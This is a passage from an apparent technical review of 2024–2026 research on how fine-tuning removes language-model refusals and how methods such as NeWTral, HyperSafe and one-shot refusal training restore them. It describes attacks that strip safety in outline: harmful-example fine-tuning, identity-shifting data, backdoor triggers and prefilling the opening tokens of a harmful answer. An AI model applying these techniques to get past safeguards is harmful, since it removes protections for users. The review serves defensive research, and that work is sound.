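The team fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 Alpaca examples. In a test of only 20 harmful prompts, IBM's Granite Guardian refused 17 (85%) before fine-tuning, none after ordinary fine-tuning and 15 (75%) after fine-tuning with the penalty. After ordinary fine-tuning, the keyword test classed every response as neither a refusal nor a harmful answer, and the distance between the activations for harmful and harmless prompts was zero. The model seems more likely to have broken than to have started helping with harmful requests.

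The keyword test doesn't suit guards well because their main job is to label requests, not write refusals. It detected refusals in only 5% of Llama Guard 3's original responses, compared with 15% after ordinary fine-tuning and 25% with the penalty.

The results for WildGuard, an open guard built on Mistral-7B, are more informative because they come from four larger benchmarks and a model judge. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its ASR from 9.2% to 17.1%, but with the penalty the ASR fell to 3.6%. On AdvBench alone, the corresponding rates were 14%, 27% and 5%. Hossain and colleagues attribute the improvement over the original model to a clearer separation between harmful and harmless prompts.

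They gave no scores for the fine-tuning task, so the penalty may have protected safety partly by stopping the guards from learning it. They also reported no results for a version with equal weights and a constant λ, so it is unclear whether the changing weights improve on a simple penalty.

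## 2026: learning a different correction for each fine-tuned model

A repair prepared in advance can suit one fine-tuned model and harm another, and a limit set before training can miss damage that develops later. Two methods from 2026, NeWTral and HyperSafe, each train a separate neural network on many fine-tuned models so that it can compute a new correction for a model it wasn't trained on. NeWTral corrects the model's weights, while HyperSafe leaves them unchanged and generates a small extra network that determines which requests to refuse.

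### Learning from pairs of adapters

In May 2026, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues proposed neural weight translation (NeWTral) in *You Snooze, You Lose*. The method is for people who download a finished LoRA adapter and attach it to a base model. They have neither the adapter's training data nor a set of safety examples, so they can't retrain it.

The team worked with base models that nobody had trained to refuse, so an ordinary adapter fails to add refusals rather than destroying existing ones. NeWTral is meant to supply the refusals that the model would have had if the adapter's publisher had included safety examples in the training data. Repairing an aligned chat model is a different task, and the team say that such a model would need its own translator.

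To teach the translator what such a correction looks like, the team trained adapters in pairs. They collected about ten datasets in each of eight fields: medicine, biomedicine, chemistry, physics, mathematics, law, finance and general academic questions. For each dataset they trained one adapter on the dataset alone and another on the same data mixed with safety examples. If the resulting updates are W_u (unsafe) and W_s (safe), the correction is

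W_s − W_u

They did this for seven base models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The average ASR was 69.8% with the unsafe adapters and 1.4% with the adapters trained with safety examples. In each field, they used eight pairs to train the translator and held back two for testing.

That gives only about 64 pairs per base model, very few for a network that must predict millions of weights. The team therefore treats each layer as a separate example, so 64 pairs from a 32-layer model provide 2,048 examples of each kind of matrix. One network handles all matrices of the same shape, so a translator works only with the base model it was built for.

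NeWTral translates the two thin matrices of an adapter, B and A, separately and never computes their product. This is risky because different pairs of matrices can have the same product, as *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) points out. If the matrices were single numbers, B = 2 and A = 3 would give an update of 6, as would B = 1 and A = 6. A translator that added 1 to each number would change the first update to 3 × 4 = 12 and the second to 2 × 7 = 14. Two adapters that behave identically could therefore behave differently after the repair.

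### A cautious expert, an aggressive expert and a router

The team tried several kinds of translator and kept two, which they call experts. The aggressive expert is a plain feed-forward network. It reduces each matrix to 512 numbers, builds a new matrix from them, and learns to minimize the squared difference between the new matrix and the safe one.

The cautious expert uses flow matching, a technique that moves the weights in many small steps. During training, the team pick a random point on the straight line between the unsafe and safe weights:

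x(t) = (1 − t) W_u + t W_s

Here t lies between 0 and 1. The network takes x(t) and W_u as input and learns to predict the direction of travel, which is W_s − W_u at every point on the line. To repair a new adapter, the method starts from the unsafe weights and follows the network's predictions from t = 0 to t = 1. If the predictions were perfect, this would produce the safe weights. If they are small or uncertain, the adapter changes little.

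A third network, the router, decides how to mix the two results for each matrix:

W_repaired = (1 − g) T_cautious(W_u) + g T_aggressive(W_u)

T stands for an expert's output, and g is a number between 0 and 1. With g = 0.25, the repaired matrix is three-quarters the cautious expert's output and one-quarter the aggressive expert's. The router computes g from six simple properties of the matrix, such as its average entry, its length and the position of its layer. During training, the router minimizes the sum of the squared distances from W_repaired to the cautious expert's output and to the safe weights.

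This sum pulls the router toward the cautious expert even when the aggressive expert's output is correct. Suppose that, for a single weight, the cautious expert gives 0, the aggressive expert gives 1 and the safe value is 1. The loss is g² + (1 − g)², which is smallest at g = 0.5, so the router stops halfway to the safe value even though it could reach it exactly. In practice, g was higher in feed-forward layers than in attention layers, and higher for law and finance than for physics and mathematics.

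### How much safety it adds and how much knowledge it keeps

The team measured ASR in three ways: with Llama Guard 3, with another trained classifier and with a check for refusal phrases. To measure usefulness, they asked each repaired model harmless questions from its field and used two automatic measures of text similarity to compare its answers with the unrepaired model's. They call the result knowledge retention. The following figures are averages over the seven base models.

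| Version | ASR | Knowledge retention |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe adapter | 69.8% | – |
| SaLoRA, applied after training | 70.1% | 97.8% |
| Safe LoRA | 54.1% | 65.8% |
| NeWTral, cautious expert | 29.9% | 95.1% |
| NeWTral, aggressive expert | 13.2% | 67.0% |
| NeWTral with router | 13.3% | 88.1% |

On these averages, the router was about as safe as the aggressive expert and kept much more of the original answers. An earlier version of the paper put retention at about 90%, and the revised version puts it at 88%.

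On four of the seven models, the router was safer than either of its two experts. For Llama-3.1-8B, its ASR was 7.4%, compared with 21.6% for the cautious expert and 22.2% for the aggressive one. This is possible because the router averages weights, and a model with averaged weights doesn't necessarily behave like an average of two models. The two largest models benefited less. On Llama-3.1-70B, the router's ASR was 20.6%, compared with 5.3% for the aggressive expert alone.

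The comparison with older methods is weak evidence of how well they work on aligned models. SaLoRA is designed to protect a model's existing refusals during training. The team turned it into a filter for finished adapters and tested it on models without refusals, where it changed almost nothing. They also ran it during training and consider that version fairer. They gave Safe LoRA the safe adapter for the field in question, which a real user wouldn't have. But Safe LoRA only projects an update, so if the base model has no refusals, removing part of the update can't restore safe behaviour.

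Knowledge retention is a weak measure of knowledge. It compares answers with the unrepaired model's answers rather than with correct ones, so a correct answer loses points if it is worded differently, and an answer that gives the wrong dose loses very few if the rest of the sentence matches. The low end of the scale is also far above zero, with Safe LoRA and the aggressive expert both scoring about 66%. The team found that the aggressive expert rewrote answers in the style of a generic assistant. If any reasonable answer to the same question would score roughly 66%, a score of 88% is about two-thirds of the way from that level to matching the original model.

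The router did less well on a separate test, in which a large Qwen model graded the depth of expert knowledge in the answers from 1 to 5. Averaged over the seven models, the cautious expert scored 2.7, the router 2.2 and the aggressive expert 2.0. By this measure, the router is much closer to the aggressive expert than its retention of 88% suggests. On Llama-3.1-8B, it scored lowest of the three, at 1.57. Some of these answers may have been refusals of harmful requests, which would lower the score without any loss of knowledge.

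The held-back adapters came from the same fields and training recipe as those the translator had learned from, so the team also tested the translator on 14 adapters downloaded from a public hub. Harmful answers fell from 49.2% to 34.9%, a much smaller improvement than on the held-back adapters. Twelve adapters became safer, and two became less safe, by 4 and 6 points. Across 1,000 pooled requests, 207 answers changed from harmful to safe and 61 from safe to harmful. The method also does not protect against a publisher who has the translator and trains an adapter to defeat it.

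Repairing an adapter on Qwen2.5-7B with the router took 565 seconds, which is slower than the description of a single pass over the weights suggests. Training a new adapter with SaLoRA took 540 seconds, and the aggressive expert alone took 3.3 seconds. The router's advantage is that the user needs no training data.

### Do the corrections really differ between fields?

Arazzi and colleagues justify using a learned translator with measurements on Qwen2.5-7B. The corrections for different fields were almost perpendicular, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.028. An adapter's update and that of its own safe version had a mean cosine similarity of 0.207. The team conclude that medical and legal adapters need different changes to become safe, and that no single direction can work for both.

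The two numbers compare different things. The 0.207 is a cosine between two whole updates, and the 0.028 is a cosine between two differences. It is also surprising that 0.207 is so low, since the two adapters share all their task data. If both updates have a length of 1, the correction between them has a length of

√(2 − 2 × 0.207) ≈ 1.26

The correction is then larger than the update it is meant to correct. Adding refusals is unlikely to require such a large change, and much of the correction may just be the difference between any two training runs.

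A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting values of LoRA's matrix A. To find out how much of the correction comes from chance, one could train two pairs of adapters on the same medical data with different seeds and take the cosine between their corrections. If it were also about 0.03, chance alone could explain the low value between medicine and law. Arazzi and colleagues report no such test.

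The closest study concerns mathematics. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same data with the same loss but two different seeds. The cosine between the two updates was only 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest, because A, LoRA's input-side matrix, starts from random values. The updates' strongest output directions had a cosine of 0.99, while their strongest input directions had a cosine of 0.07. Mixing the two updates in equal parts barely changed the loss, so the researchers regard them as the same solution in different weights.

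The cosine of 0.207 between an adapter and its safe version falls inside that range, so chance could account for much of the gap. But the cosine between seeds rose with the learning rate, so chance may have mattered less in the adapters of Arazzi and colleagues, whose learning rate was four times the highest that Nikolich and colleagues tried.

Experiments with image classifiers suggest the opposite. *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026) reports a mean cosine of 0.424 between adapters trained for the same model and task with different seeds. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera, 2026) reports 0.014 for the same model with different tasks. In those models, a low cosine did reflect a different task. Neither experiment involved safety or measured differences between adapters, so it remains unclear whether the same is true of NeWTral's corrections.

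Almost perpendicular updates are also common among adapters in general. In *Mostly Reading* (2026), 150 adapters that had each learned a different document had a mean cosine of 0.0066, and adapters for closely related documents were nearly as perpendicular as the rest. That mean was still far above chance, because random updates of the same shape would have had cosines within a few hundred-thousandths of zero. A small positive cosine between large updates can therefore indicate that they have something in common.

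### Could one direction still restore safety?

Applying the medical correction to the legal adapter, at the best possible scale, removes a fraction c² of the squared distance to the safe weights, where c is the cosine between the medical and legal corrections. For c = 0.028, that is only 0.08%, so a fixed direction seems very unlikely to work.

But most of that distance may be unrelated to safety. Suppose a model has three weights and refuses harmful requests once the first weight rises by 1. The medical adapter's correction is (1, 6, 0) and the legal adapter's is (1, 0, 6), where each 6 comes from randomness in training. Their cosine similarity is 1/37, or 0.027, almost the same as the measured value. The fixed correction (1, 0, 0) fully restores both adapters' refusals, even though it removes only 2.7% of the squared distance for each.

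If all corrections consist of a common part and unrelated individual parts, a mean cosine of 0.028 implies that the common part is about 17% (√0.028) of each correction's length. The paper also gives two averages between fields, 0.034 and 0.141, which are hard to reconcile. At 0.141, the common part would be 38% of the length. Neither percentage is evidence of whether the common part is enough to restore refusals. The direct test is to average the corrections from the training adapters, which cancels most of the individual parts, then add the result to a new adapter at several strengths and measure both ASR and knowledge.

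NeWTral's own results show how little distance in weight space says about behaviour. On average, the cautious expert's step was 0.23 times as long as the true correction and had a cosine of 0.10 with it. The squared distance to the safe weights after such a step, as a share of the original squared distance, is

1 − 2 × 0.23 × 0.10 + 0.23² = 1 − 0.046 + 0.053 = 1.007

On these averages, the repaired adapter ends no closer to the safe weights than it began, yet the cautious expert lowered the average ASR from 69.8% to 29.9%. If a step can remove more than half of the harmful answers without bringing the adapter closer to the safe weights, the 0.08% figure can't rule out a fixed correction.

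The aggressive expert is further evidence that the safe weights don't have to differ much between fields. It maps all fields to nearly the same region, with a cosine of 0.909 between them, and its training objective encourages this. If two similar adapters have safe versions (1, 5) and (1, −5) and nothing in the unsafe weights indicates which is right, the guess with the smallest squared error is (1, 0). The network learns the common part and drops whatever it can't predict, including much of the expertise. The resulting models were among the safest in the study, so nearly uniform weights were enough to produce refusals in every field. The reason to treat each adapter differently is to preserve its expertise.

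Even the cautious expert is limited to a fixed set of directions. Its last layer builds every correction by mixing 512 learned patterns and adding a constant, although a matrix of rank 32 and width 4,096 has 131,072 entries. The patterns are the same for all adapters of a given base model, and only the amount of each one changes. NeWTral's success is therefore evidence against using one direction at one strength for every adapter, but it is consistent with a fixed subspace in which each adapter gets its own mixture. Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments give reason to doubt that such a subspace would affect only safety.

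### HyperSafe: a new side network for each model

*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, July 2026) avoids the problem of editing shared weights by leaving the fine-tuned model's weights unchanged. It attaches a small side network that reads the model's activations as the model processes a prompt and produces a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.5, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise, the fine-tuned model answers as usual.

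The side network has 12 layers and adds 3–4% to the number of parameters. Each of its layers combines the activations from a layer of the main model with the output of the side layer before it:

input = μ × (reduced activations of the main model) + (1 − μ) × (previous side layer)

where μ is a number between 0 and 1 that can differ between layers. Because it uses the fine-tuned model's own activations, the same side network can give different scores when attached to different models.

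Training a side network for every new model would take harmful examples and computing time. HyperSafe therefore uses a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. It works from a "fingerprint" of the fine-tuned model. The operator runs 50 ordinary prompts from the model's field through it and averages the activations at the last token in each layer:

a_l = average over the prompts of h_l(x)

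Here h_l(x) is the activation in layer l for prompt x. The hypernetwork separates the direction of each average from its length because the two may carry different information about what fine-tuning changed. It then generates the side network in one pass. This takes less than a minute and needs no harmful examples.

To train the hypernetwork, Aliev and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct on 22 datasets with LoRA. They trained a side network for each resulting model, using about 7,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails and ordinary prompts from the model's own dataset. The hypernetwork then learned to reproduce the side networks' weights and to classify prompts correctly. All the side networks started from the same initial weights. Otherwise, two that behaved the same way might have had very different weights, as LoRA adapters trained with different seeds do, and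 the hypernetwork would have had no consistent target.

In each of three rounds, the team trained the hypernetwork on 18 datasets and tested it on models fine-tuned on the other four. The table gives averages over the 12 held-out datasets. The harmful prompts come from a part of BeaverTails that the team didn't use for training.

| Version | Llama-3-8B, harmful responses / task score | Qwen2-7B, harmful responses / task score |
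|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4.0% / 47.7% | 3.6% / 53.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 22.4% / 69.3% | 19.2% / 73.0% |
| Fine-tuned, with HyperSafe | 0.1% / 68.5% | 0.1% / 72.8% |

The average was also 0.0% or 0.1% on AdvBench and another set of harmful requests, neither of which appeared in training. If these results hold elsewhere, HyperSafe makes models safer than they were before fine-tuning and barely reduces their usefulness.

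The averages obscure losses on some tasks. With HyperSafe, Llama-3's accuracy at sorting news articles fell from 94.1% to 90.6%, and its score on Dolly fell from 37.8% to 34.4%. Since HyperSafe changes an answer only by replacing it with a refusal, nearly all of this loss must come from refusing harmless prompts, including at least 3.5% of the articles in the news test. Reports of wars and crimes could plausibly trigger the filter, though Qwen2 showed no such loss.

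Those were ordinary test questions. Aliev and colleagues didn't run an over-refusal benchmark such as XSTest, where a filter this strict would be most likely to make mistakes. When they removed the part of the training that checks safe prompts, harmful responses stayed at zero, but average accuracy on four tasks fell from 61.6% to 48.9% because the side network blocked too much.

In a comparison with HyperSafe, Llama Guard 4, a separate classifier with 12 billion parameters, missed 6.5% of the AdvBench prompts and 53.6% of the BeaverTails prompts. HyperSafe's figures were 0.0% and 0.1%. The BeaverTails gap is partly because HyperSafe was trained on prompts from the same collection. The figures also seem to measure different things. Without any filter, the fine-tuned Llama models gave harmful responses to only 22.4% of the BeaverTails prompts, so 53.6% can't be a rate of harmful responses.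 It must be the share of prompts that Llama Guard failed to flag, including many that the model would have refused or answered harmlessly.

It is less clear that each model needs its own side network. When the team left prompts from a model's own field out of the fingerprinting, average accuracy fell by only 1.5 points and harmful responses rose from 0.1% to 0.3%. They also generated side networks for models fine-tuned with LoRA and attached them unchanged to fully fine-tuned models trained on the same four datasets. Harmful responses fell from 14.6% to 0.1%, and accuracy fell from 85.7% to 85.5%. The starting rates in this test are uncertain, because the LoRA model for science questions gave 8.6% harmful responses here and 41.7% in the main results. But the transfer shows that a side network can work on a model it wasn't generated for. The published ablations don't include attaching a single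 side network to all 12 held-out models, a test that would show how much the hypernetwork adds.

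## 2025 to 2026: evidence that lost safety can be avoided or cheaply restored

NeWTral and HyperSafe each need dozens of specially trained models before they can repair a new one. Other researchers doubt that this much preparation is necessary. They report that gentler training avoids most of the damage, and that a few training steps on one to fifty refusals can undo it afterwards. If they are right, changing billions of weights can damage a model's behaviour in a fairly simple way, and a simple remedy may be enough.

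### Safety in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (June 2024) that alignment mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the team forced the unaligned base model to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that instructions rarely follow an apology. Alignment can therefore produce refusals just by making such openings likely.

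Refusals of this kind are easy to lose. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned model continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases. Fine-tuning it on 100 harmful examples changed the probabilities of the first tokens more than those of later ones, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps.

To protect the opening, the team developed constrained fine-tuning, the method that Goel and colleagues later compared with their adaptive penalty. It multiplies each token's gradient by

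w = 2σ(β(log p_aligned − log p_tuned))

where σ(x) is e^x / (1 + e^x) and the two probabilities are those that the aligned and fine-tuned models give the token. The strength β is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once fine-tuning has doubled a token's probability, w is 0.4 with β = 2 but 0.97 with β = 0.1, so learning slows much sooner in the opening. After training on 100 harmful examples, the ASR was 4.6% instead of 88.9%. On dialogue summaries, the constraint lowered the ASR from 23.4% to 3.2% and the summary score from 51.7% to 50.1%. On school mathematics it cost 4.3 points of accuracy, although ordinary fine-tuning had raised the ASR only to 3.3%.

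Later researchers build on this idea. *ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the early intervention but replaces the refusal phrase with an explicit assessment of the request. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) criticizes earlier defences that guard the first few tokens during generation for handling borderline prompts inconsistently.

The first token's probability depends on every layer, so safety behavior that is decided in the first few tokens can still involve many weights. This is compatible with Ponkshe and colleagues' failure to find a separate safety subspace. But the small number of tokens suggests that the model may need to relearn very little to become safe again.

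### Gentler training

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that poor training settings cause much of the safety loss from fine-tuning on harmless data. Their default settings, a learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of eight examples, followed the 2023 experiments. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, they then tried learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005, batches of 16 to 256, and gradient accumulation, which combines the gradients of several batches before each step. They trained models with lower learning rates for more passes over the data to compensate for the smaller updates. Lower learning rates, larger batches and more accumulation all reduced the ASR.

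They also tested weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights during training. Each cell below gives the ASR, then the MT-Bench conversation score.

| Fine-tuning data | Default settings | Best settings | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 16.0% / 4.46 | 4.6% / 4.89 | 2.7% / 4.33 |
| Alpaca | 18.5% / 4.98 | 8.1% / 4.67 | 3.1% / 5.38 |
| Identity-shifting examples | 45.8% / 3.03 | 0.0% / 3.03 | 0.0% / 4.62 |

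These ASRs come from a search for refusal phrases, but a GPT-4o judge ranked the three versions in the same order on every dataset. None of the runs used safety data. The dataset also mattered, since fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction collection, left the ASR at 0.0%.

The utility scores are less convincing because MT-Bench tests general conversation, which the original model could already do. Hsu and colleagues measured 6.31 for the same model before fine-tuning, higher than any score in the table, though the judges may have differed. A method that prevented all learning might therefore score best on both measures. A fairer test would use a task that the original model does badly, such as the dialogue summaries in the Safe LoRA experiments.

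The success of weight averaging is also hard to explain. The method updates the average after each step by the rule

θ_average ← η θ_average + (1 − η) θ

Kim and colleagues give η as 0.1 when describing their experiments and 0.25 in a comparison of settings. Even at 0.25, the original weights would make up only 0.25¹⁰, about a millionth, of the average after ten steps, so the average can't preserve the original model in the way they describe. If training continued from the average each time, the rule would only shorten each step by a quarter. The formula doesn't explain the low ASRs, though they may be real.

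Gentler training gave much less protection against jailbreaks. After training on Dolly, Llama-2's ASR on one set of jailbreak prompts was 57.5% with the default settings, 48.9% with the best settings and 37.3% with averaging. The team also tested harmless prompts written in the same style, as a rough check for over-refusal. The best settings lowered the score on these from 80.5% to 74.8%, while with averaging it was 80.0%.

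### Repair with a single refusal

Gentler training is no help once someone has already damaged a model. For that case, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, propose training the model on one more example, a harmful request with a refusal. They choose it from 256 candidates by asking how the model would behave after training on each. The best candidate minimizes

average KL(original, repaired) on harmful prompts + average KL(fine-tuned, repaired) on task prompts

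KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Goel and colleagues' penalty also uses. The first term favours a model that responds to harmful prompts as the original did, and the second favours one that keeps what it learned from the task.

Only the repair uses a single example; this search needs many harmful prompts and task examples. But the search doesn't have to be repeated for every model. The main experiments all used the same 16-word example, a question about bypassing security checks and a brief refusal. Training on it for ten passes took one or two minutes. The table shows the ASR before and after the repair.

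| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5% → 0.0% | 98.5% → 16.4% | 98.8% → 10.0% |
| Identity-shifting examples | 84.5% → 0.0% | 81.8% → 15.5% | 90.3% → 9.7% |
| Backdoor, trigger present | 92.7% → 0.0% | 82.4% → 18.2% | 92.7% → 10.6% |
| Mathematics and 100 harmful examples | 93.6% → 0.0% | 97.0% → 17.3% | 96.4% → 10.0% |

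In the last row, the repair changed mathematics accuracy by at most 0.1 points. The results were similar after training on 1,000 harmful examples, and even when the harmful data paired the repair question with a harmful answer. OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples, and repairing GPT-4.1 with ten lowered its attack success rate (ASR) from 96.4% to 0.0%.

These results are remarkable for so little training, but the repair isn't always the safest option. Mistral trained on harmless mathematics had an ASR of 16.4% with the repair and 1.8% with SPF, the method from *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. The two studies' figures for unprotected models mostly agree, but for Llama trained on database queries the task scores are the same while the ASRs are 18.5% and 28.5%, so one of the ASRs may be a mistake.

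The choice of example affects how much safety is restored. On a Llama-2 model with an ASR of 95.2%, three general refusals lowered the rate to between 0.0% and 0.3%. A refusal to write malware lowered it only to 16.4%, and a refusal to give personal financial advice lowered it only to 15.2%. Adding more examples barely improved safety and made the models noticeably worse at their task.

One successful example, from a public dataset, pairs a request to say something bad with a reply saying that the assistant doesn't understand. Training on it lowered the ASR of both Llama models to 0.0%, although the reply doesn't object to anything harmful. This is worrying because the repair may be teaching a general reluctance to answer. Good scores on mathematics problems and database queries can't rule this out, because those tasks look nothing like harmful requests.

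### Why one example might be enough

Zhang and colleagues explain their results by the structure of the safety gradient. A few directions held most of its energy, as in the SPF experiments, and the gradient from a single refusal had largely the same directions as the gradient from the full set. Different refusals therefore seem to change the weights in much the same way.

Any short example, on any subject, would show some of this concentration, because the gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, one for each token, and has low rank when there are few tokens. The overlap between different refusals is better evidence, although the refusals are worded similarly.

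The team then applied only the 20 strongest directions, in a correction of the form

Δθ = −αη Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

where η is now the learning rate, σᵢ is the strength of direction i, uᵢ and vᵢ are its output and input parts, and α sets the size of the correction. This restored safety too, but only in a narrow range. With α below 0.8, many harmful answers remained, and above 1.2 the model refused so many harmless requests that its task score dropped rapidly. This is the only mention of over-refusal in the study's results, and it gives no rate for the ordinary one-example repair.

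They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of training steps needed depends on the number of directions in which the loss curves sharply, not on the number of weights. Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten passes, as the theorem suggests. However, the theorem concerns how fast the training loss falls, and the training loss here is measured on a single refusal. The theorem can therefore explain why a model quickly learns to refuse the training example, a question about security checks, but not why it then refuses other requests, such as one for help building a bomb.

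### Does the model still recognize harmful requests?

Guo and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned model still recognizes harmful requests, and that fine-tuning disrupts only the last stage of processing, which turns recognition into refusal and which they call routing. This would explain why a few refusals are enough to restore safety, since the model can already recognize harmful requests and refuse, and they would only have to reconnect the two.

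Their first evidence comes from sharpness, their term for the Fisher information along each matrix's most sensitive direction. Alignment had lowered sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, it rose 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science questions in the output matrix of the last feed-forward layer. Sharpness kept falling in the middle layers.

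This rise could be a symptom of the lost refusals rather than their cause. The team computed sharpness from the gradients of fixed refusals, and a gradient grows as its target becomes less probable. For a single token of probability p, the gradient is roughly proportional to 1 − p, and Fisher information uses the gradient's square. If p falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the square of 1 − p rises sixteenfold, from 0.01 to 0.16. This effect wouldn't explain why the rise was limited to the last layers, so the location of the rise is more informative than its size.

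The best evidence that the fine-tuned model still recognizes harmful requests comes from translating each layer's activations into token scores. The scores of refusal words still rose through the later layers, but those of compliant words rose earlier and higher, so the model complied.

The team also copied activations from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one at the position where the response begins. Copying them after the last layer restored 96.9% of the aligned model's preference for refusal words. But the model does very little computation between that point and choosing the first token, so the copy should restore close to 100% no matter which layers fine-tuning damaged. Showing that the last layer is responsible would require swapping only that layer's weights.

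Restoring safety nevertheless took very few examples. The team started with versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B that had been trained further on 256 or about 10,000 refusals and had an ASR of 0%. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the ASR back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

Starting the response with a fixed opening such as "I'm sorry" also helped, without further training. After Llama was fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, the opening lowered its ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 extra refusals and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000. The team take this as further evidence that safety knowledge survives, but the effect may come from ordinary language learning, because the unaligned Llama-2 model in the 2024 experiments responded to an apology in the same way.

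Repair usually had little effect on general benchmarks. The one clear exception was BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about passages. The table shows scores before and after repair for the versions with 10,000 extra refusals, which the team had fine-tuned on 5,000 Alpaca examples.

| Model and type of fine-tuning | BoolQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 66.5% → 55.8% | 27.6% → 28.1% |
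| Qwen2.5-7B, full | 78.6% → 65.5% | 48.5% → 50.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 85.2% → 85.2% | 63.2% → 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 86.9% → 86.3% | 70.5% → 71.4% |

After full fine-tuning, both models lost more than ten points on BoolQ. Llama's stable MMLU score doesn't show that its abilities were preserved, because full fine-tuning had already reduced the score almost to the 25% expected from guessing. The LoRA results are much better evidence that safety can be restored with little loss of ability, since those models still had abilities to lose.

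Some of this damage was probably avoidable, because the full fine-tuning runs used a learning rate of 0.00005, the highest that Kim and colleagues tried on Llama-2 and the one they found most harmful. Selecting safer data reduced the damage but did not prevent it. When the team picked the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data, the attack success rate for the version with 256 refusals still rose to 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for random examples.

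### Why a training step can do what a fixed vector can't

A training step on a refusal uses the gradient at the fine-tuned model's weights, so the correction is specific to that model. In the two-weight examples, the two models needed perpendicular corrections. No fixed vector can supply both, but the gradient can point along the first weight in one model and along the second in the other. Because the gradient comes from the final weights, it also doesn't matter if the sensitive directions turned during fine-tuning, which is the problem Springer and colleagues raised. The same applies to training on pairs of responses, as in direct preference optimization.

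Such a repair doesn't need a safety-specific direction either. Suppose that moving one unit along some direction raises the refusal rate by 50 percentage points and lowers task accuracy by 2 points. Restoring 25 points of refusals then lowers accuracy by one point. Projection can lower accuracy far more along the same direction, because it removes the update's entire component there, including any task learning. Ponkshe and colleagues' results are therefore a reason to expect some loss of accuracy from a repair, but not necessarily a large one.

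### Access, durability and unfamiliar prompts

Access to training is harder to get than safety data, which is rarely the obstacle because anyone can write ten refusals. Kim and colleagues' settings help only those who control the original fine-tuning, and the other repairs require permission to train the finished model. A company that can only run the model could add a fixed apology, but without a separate filter to decide when to use it, the apology would appear in every response.

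*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes a possible filter. It inserts the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a response and reads the activations there. Harmful and harmless responses were easier to tell apart at these tokens than at the last ordinary token, and the separation improved as the response got longer. The filter requires access to the model's activations, which customers of a closed model don't usually have.

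Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues report fine-tuning a repaired model again, but Guo and colleagues' experiments with extra refusals give an idea of what would happen. The Llama version with 256 extra refusals started at 0% and rose to 85.7% after 100 Alpaca examples, compared with 75.4% for the ordinary model. With 10,000 refusals, it still rose to 59.6%. A repair with ten or fifty refusals is unlikely to last longer, so each new round of fine-tuning would probably need another repair. A company can manage this if it controls every round, which a developer who publishes the weights does not.

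Experiments by Qi and colleagues in 2024 suggest that refusals become more durable when a model is trained on examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. After they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat this way, attacks that supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer succeeded 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. Later fine-tuning on harmless data also did less damage to the model's safety, though fine-tuning on harmful data could still break it.

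Researchers have rarely tested these lightweight repairs on unfamiliar prompts. Zhang and colleagues kept their test requests separate from the candidate examples, so their models learned to refuse requests they hadn't seen, but these were mostly plain requests rather than jailbreaks. Guo and colleagues measured the loss of safety on three benchmarks but recovery on only one, and they didn't measure over-refusal. Supplying the first few tokens of a harmful answer easily bypassed the refusals that Bach and colleagues restored. A model repaired with one or ten short refusals could have the same weakness, because those examples train it only on how to begin a response.

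## 2026: what side-by-side comparisons show about safety and usefulness

Comparing methods can show that one makes a worse trade-off between safety and usefulness than another, but it can't easily show that a loss of usefulness is unavoidable, because an untried method or setting might do better.

### When safety and usefulness have to conflict

In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025), Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues mathematically analyse the trade-off between safety and capability for two ways of protecting safety during fine-tuning. One limits how far the loss on safety examples may rise, and the other limits how far the weights may move from the aligned ones. The trade-off depends on how closely the safety examples resemble the original alignment data, how much the safety and task prompts overlap, and the shape of the safety loss around the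 aligned weights.

A single prompt is enough to show why overlap matters. Suppose the task data pairs this prompt with an answer and the safety data pairs it with a refusal. If the model answers with probability p and otherwise refuses, the two losses are

L_task = −log p and L_safety = −log(1 − p)

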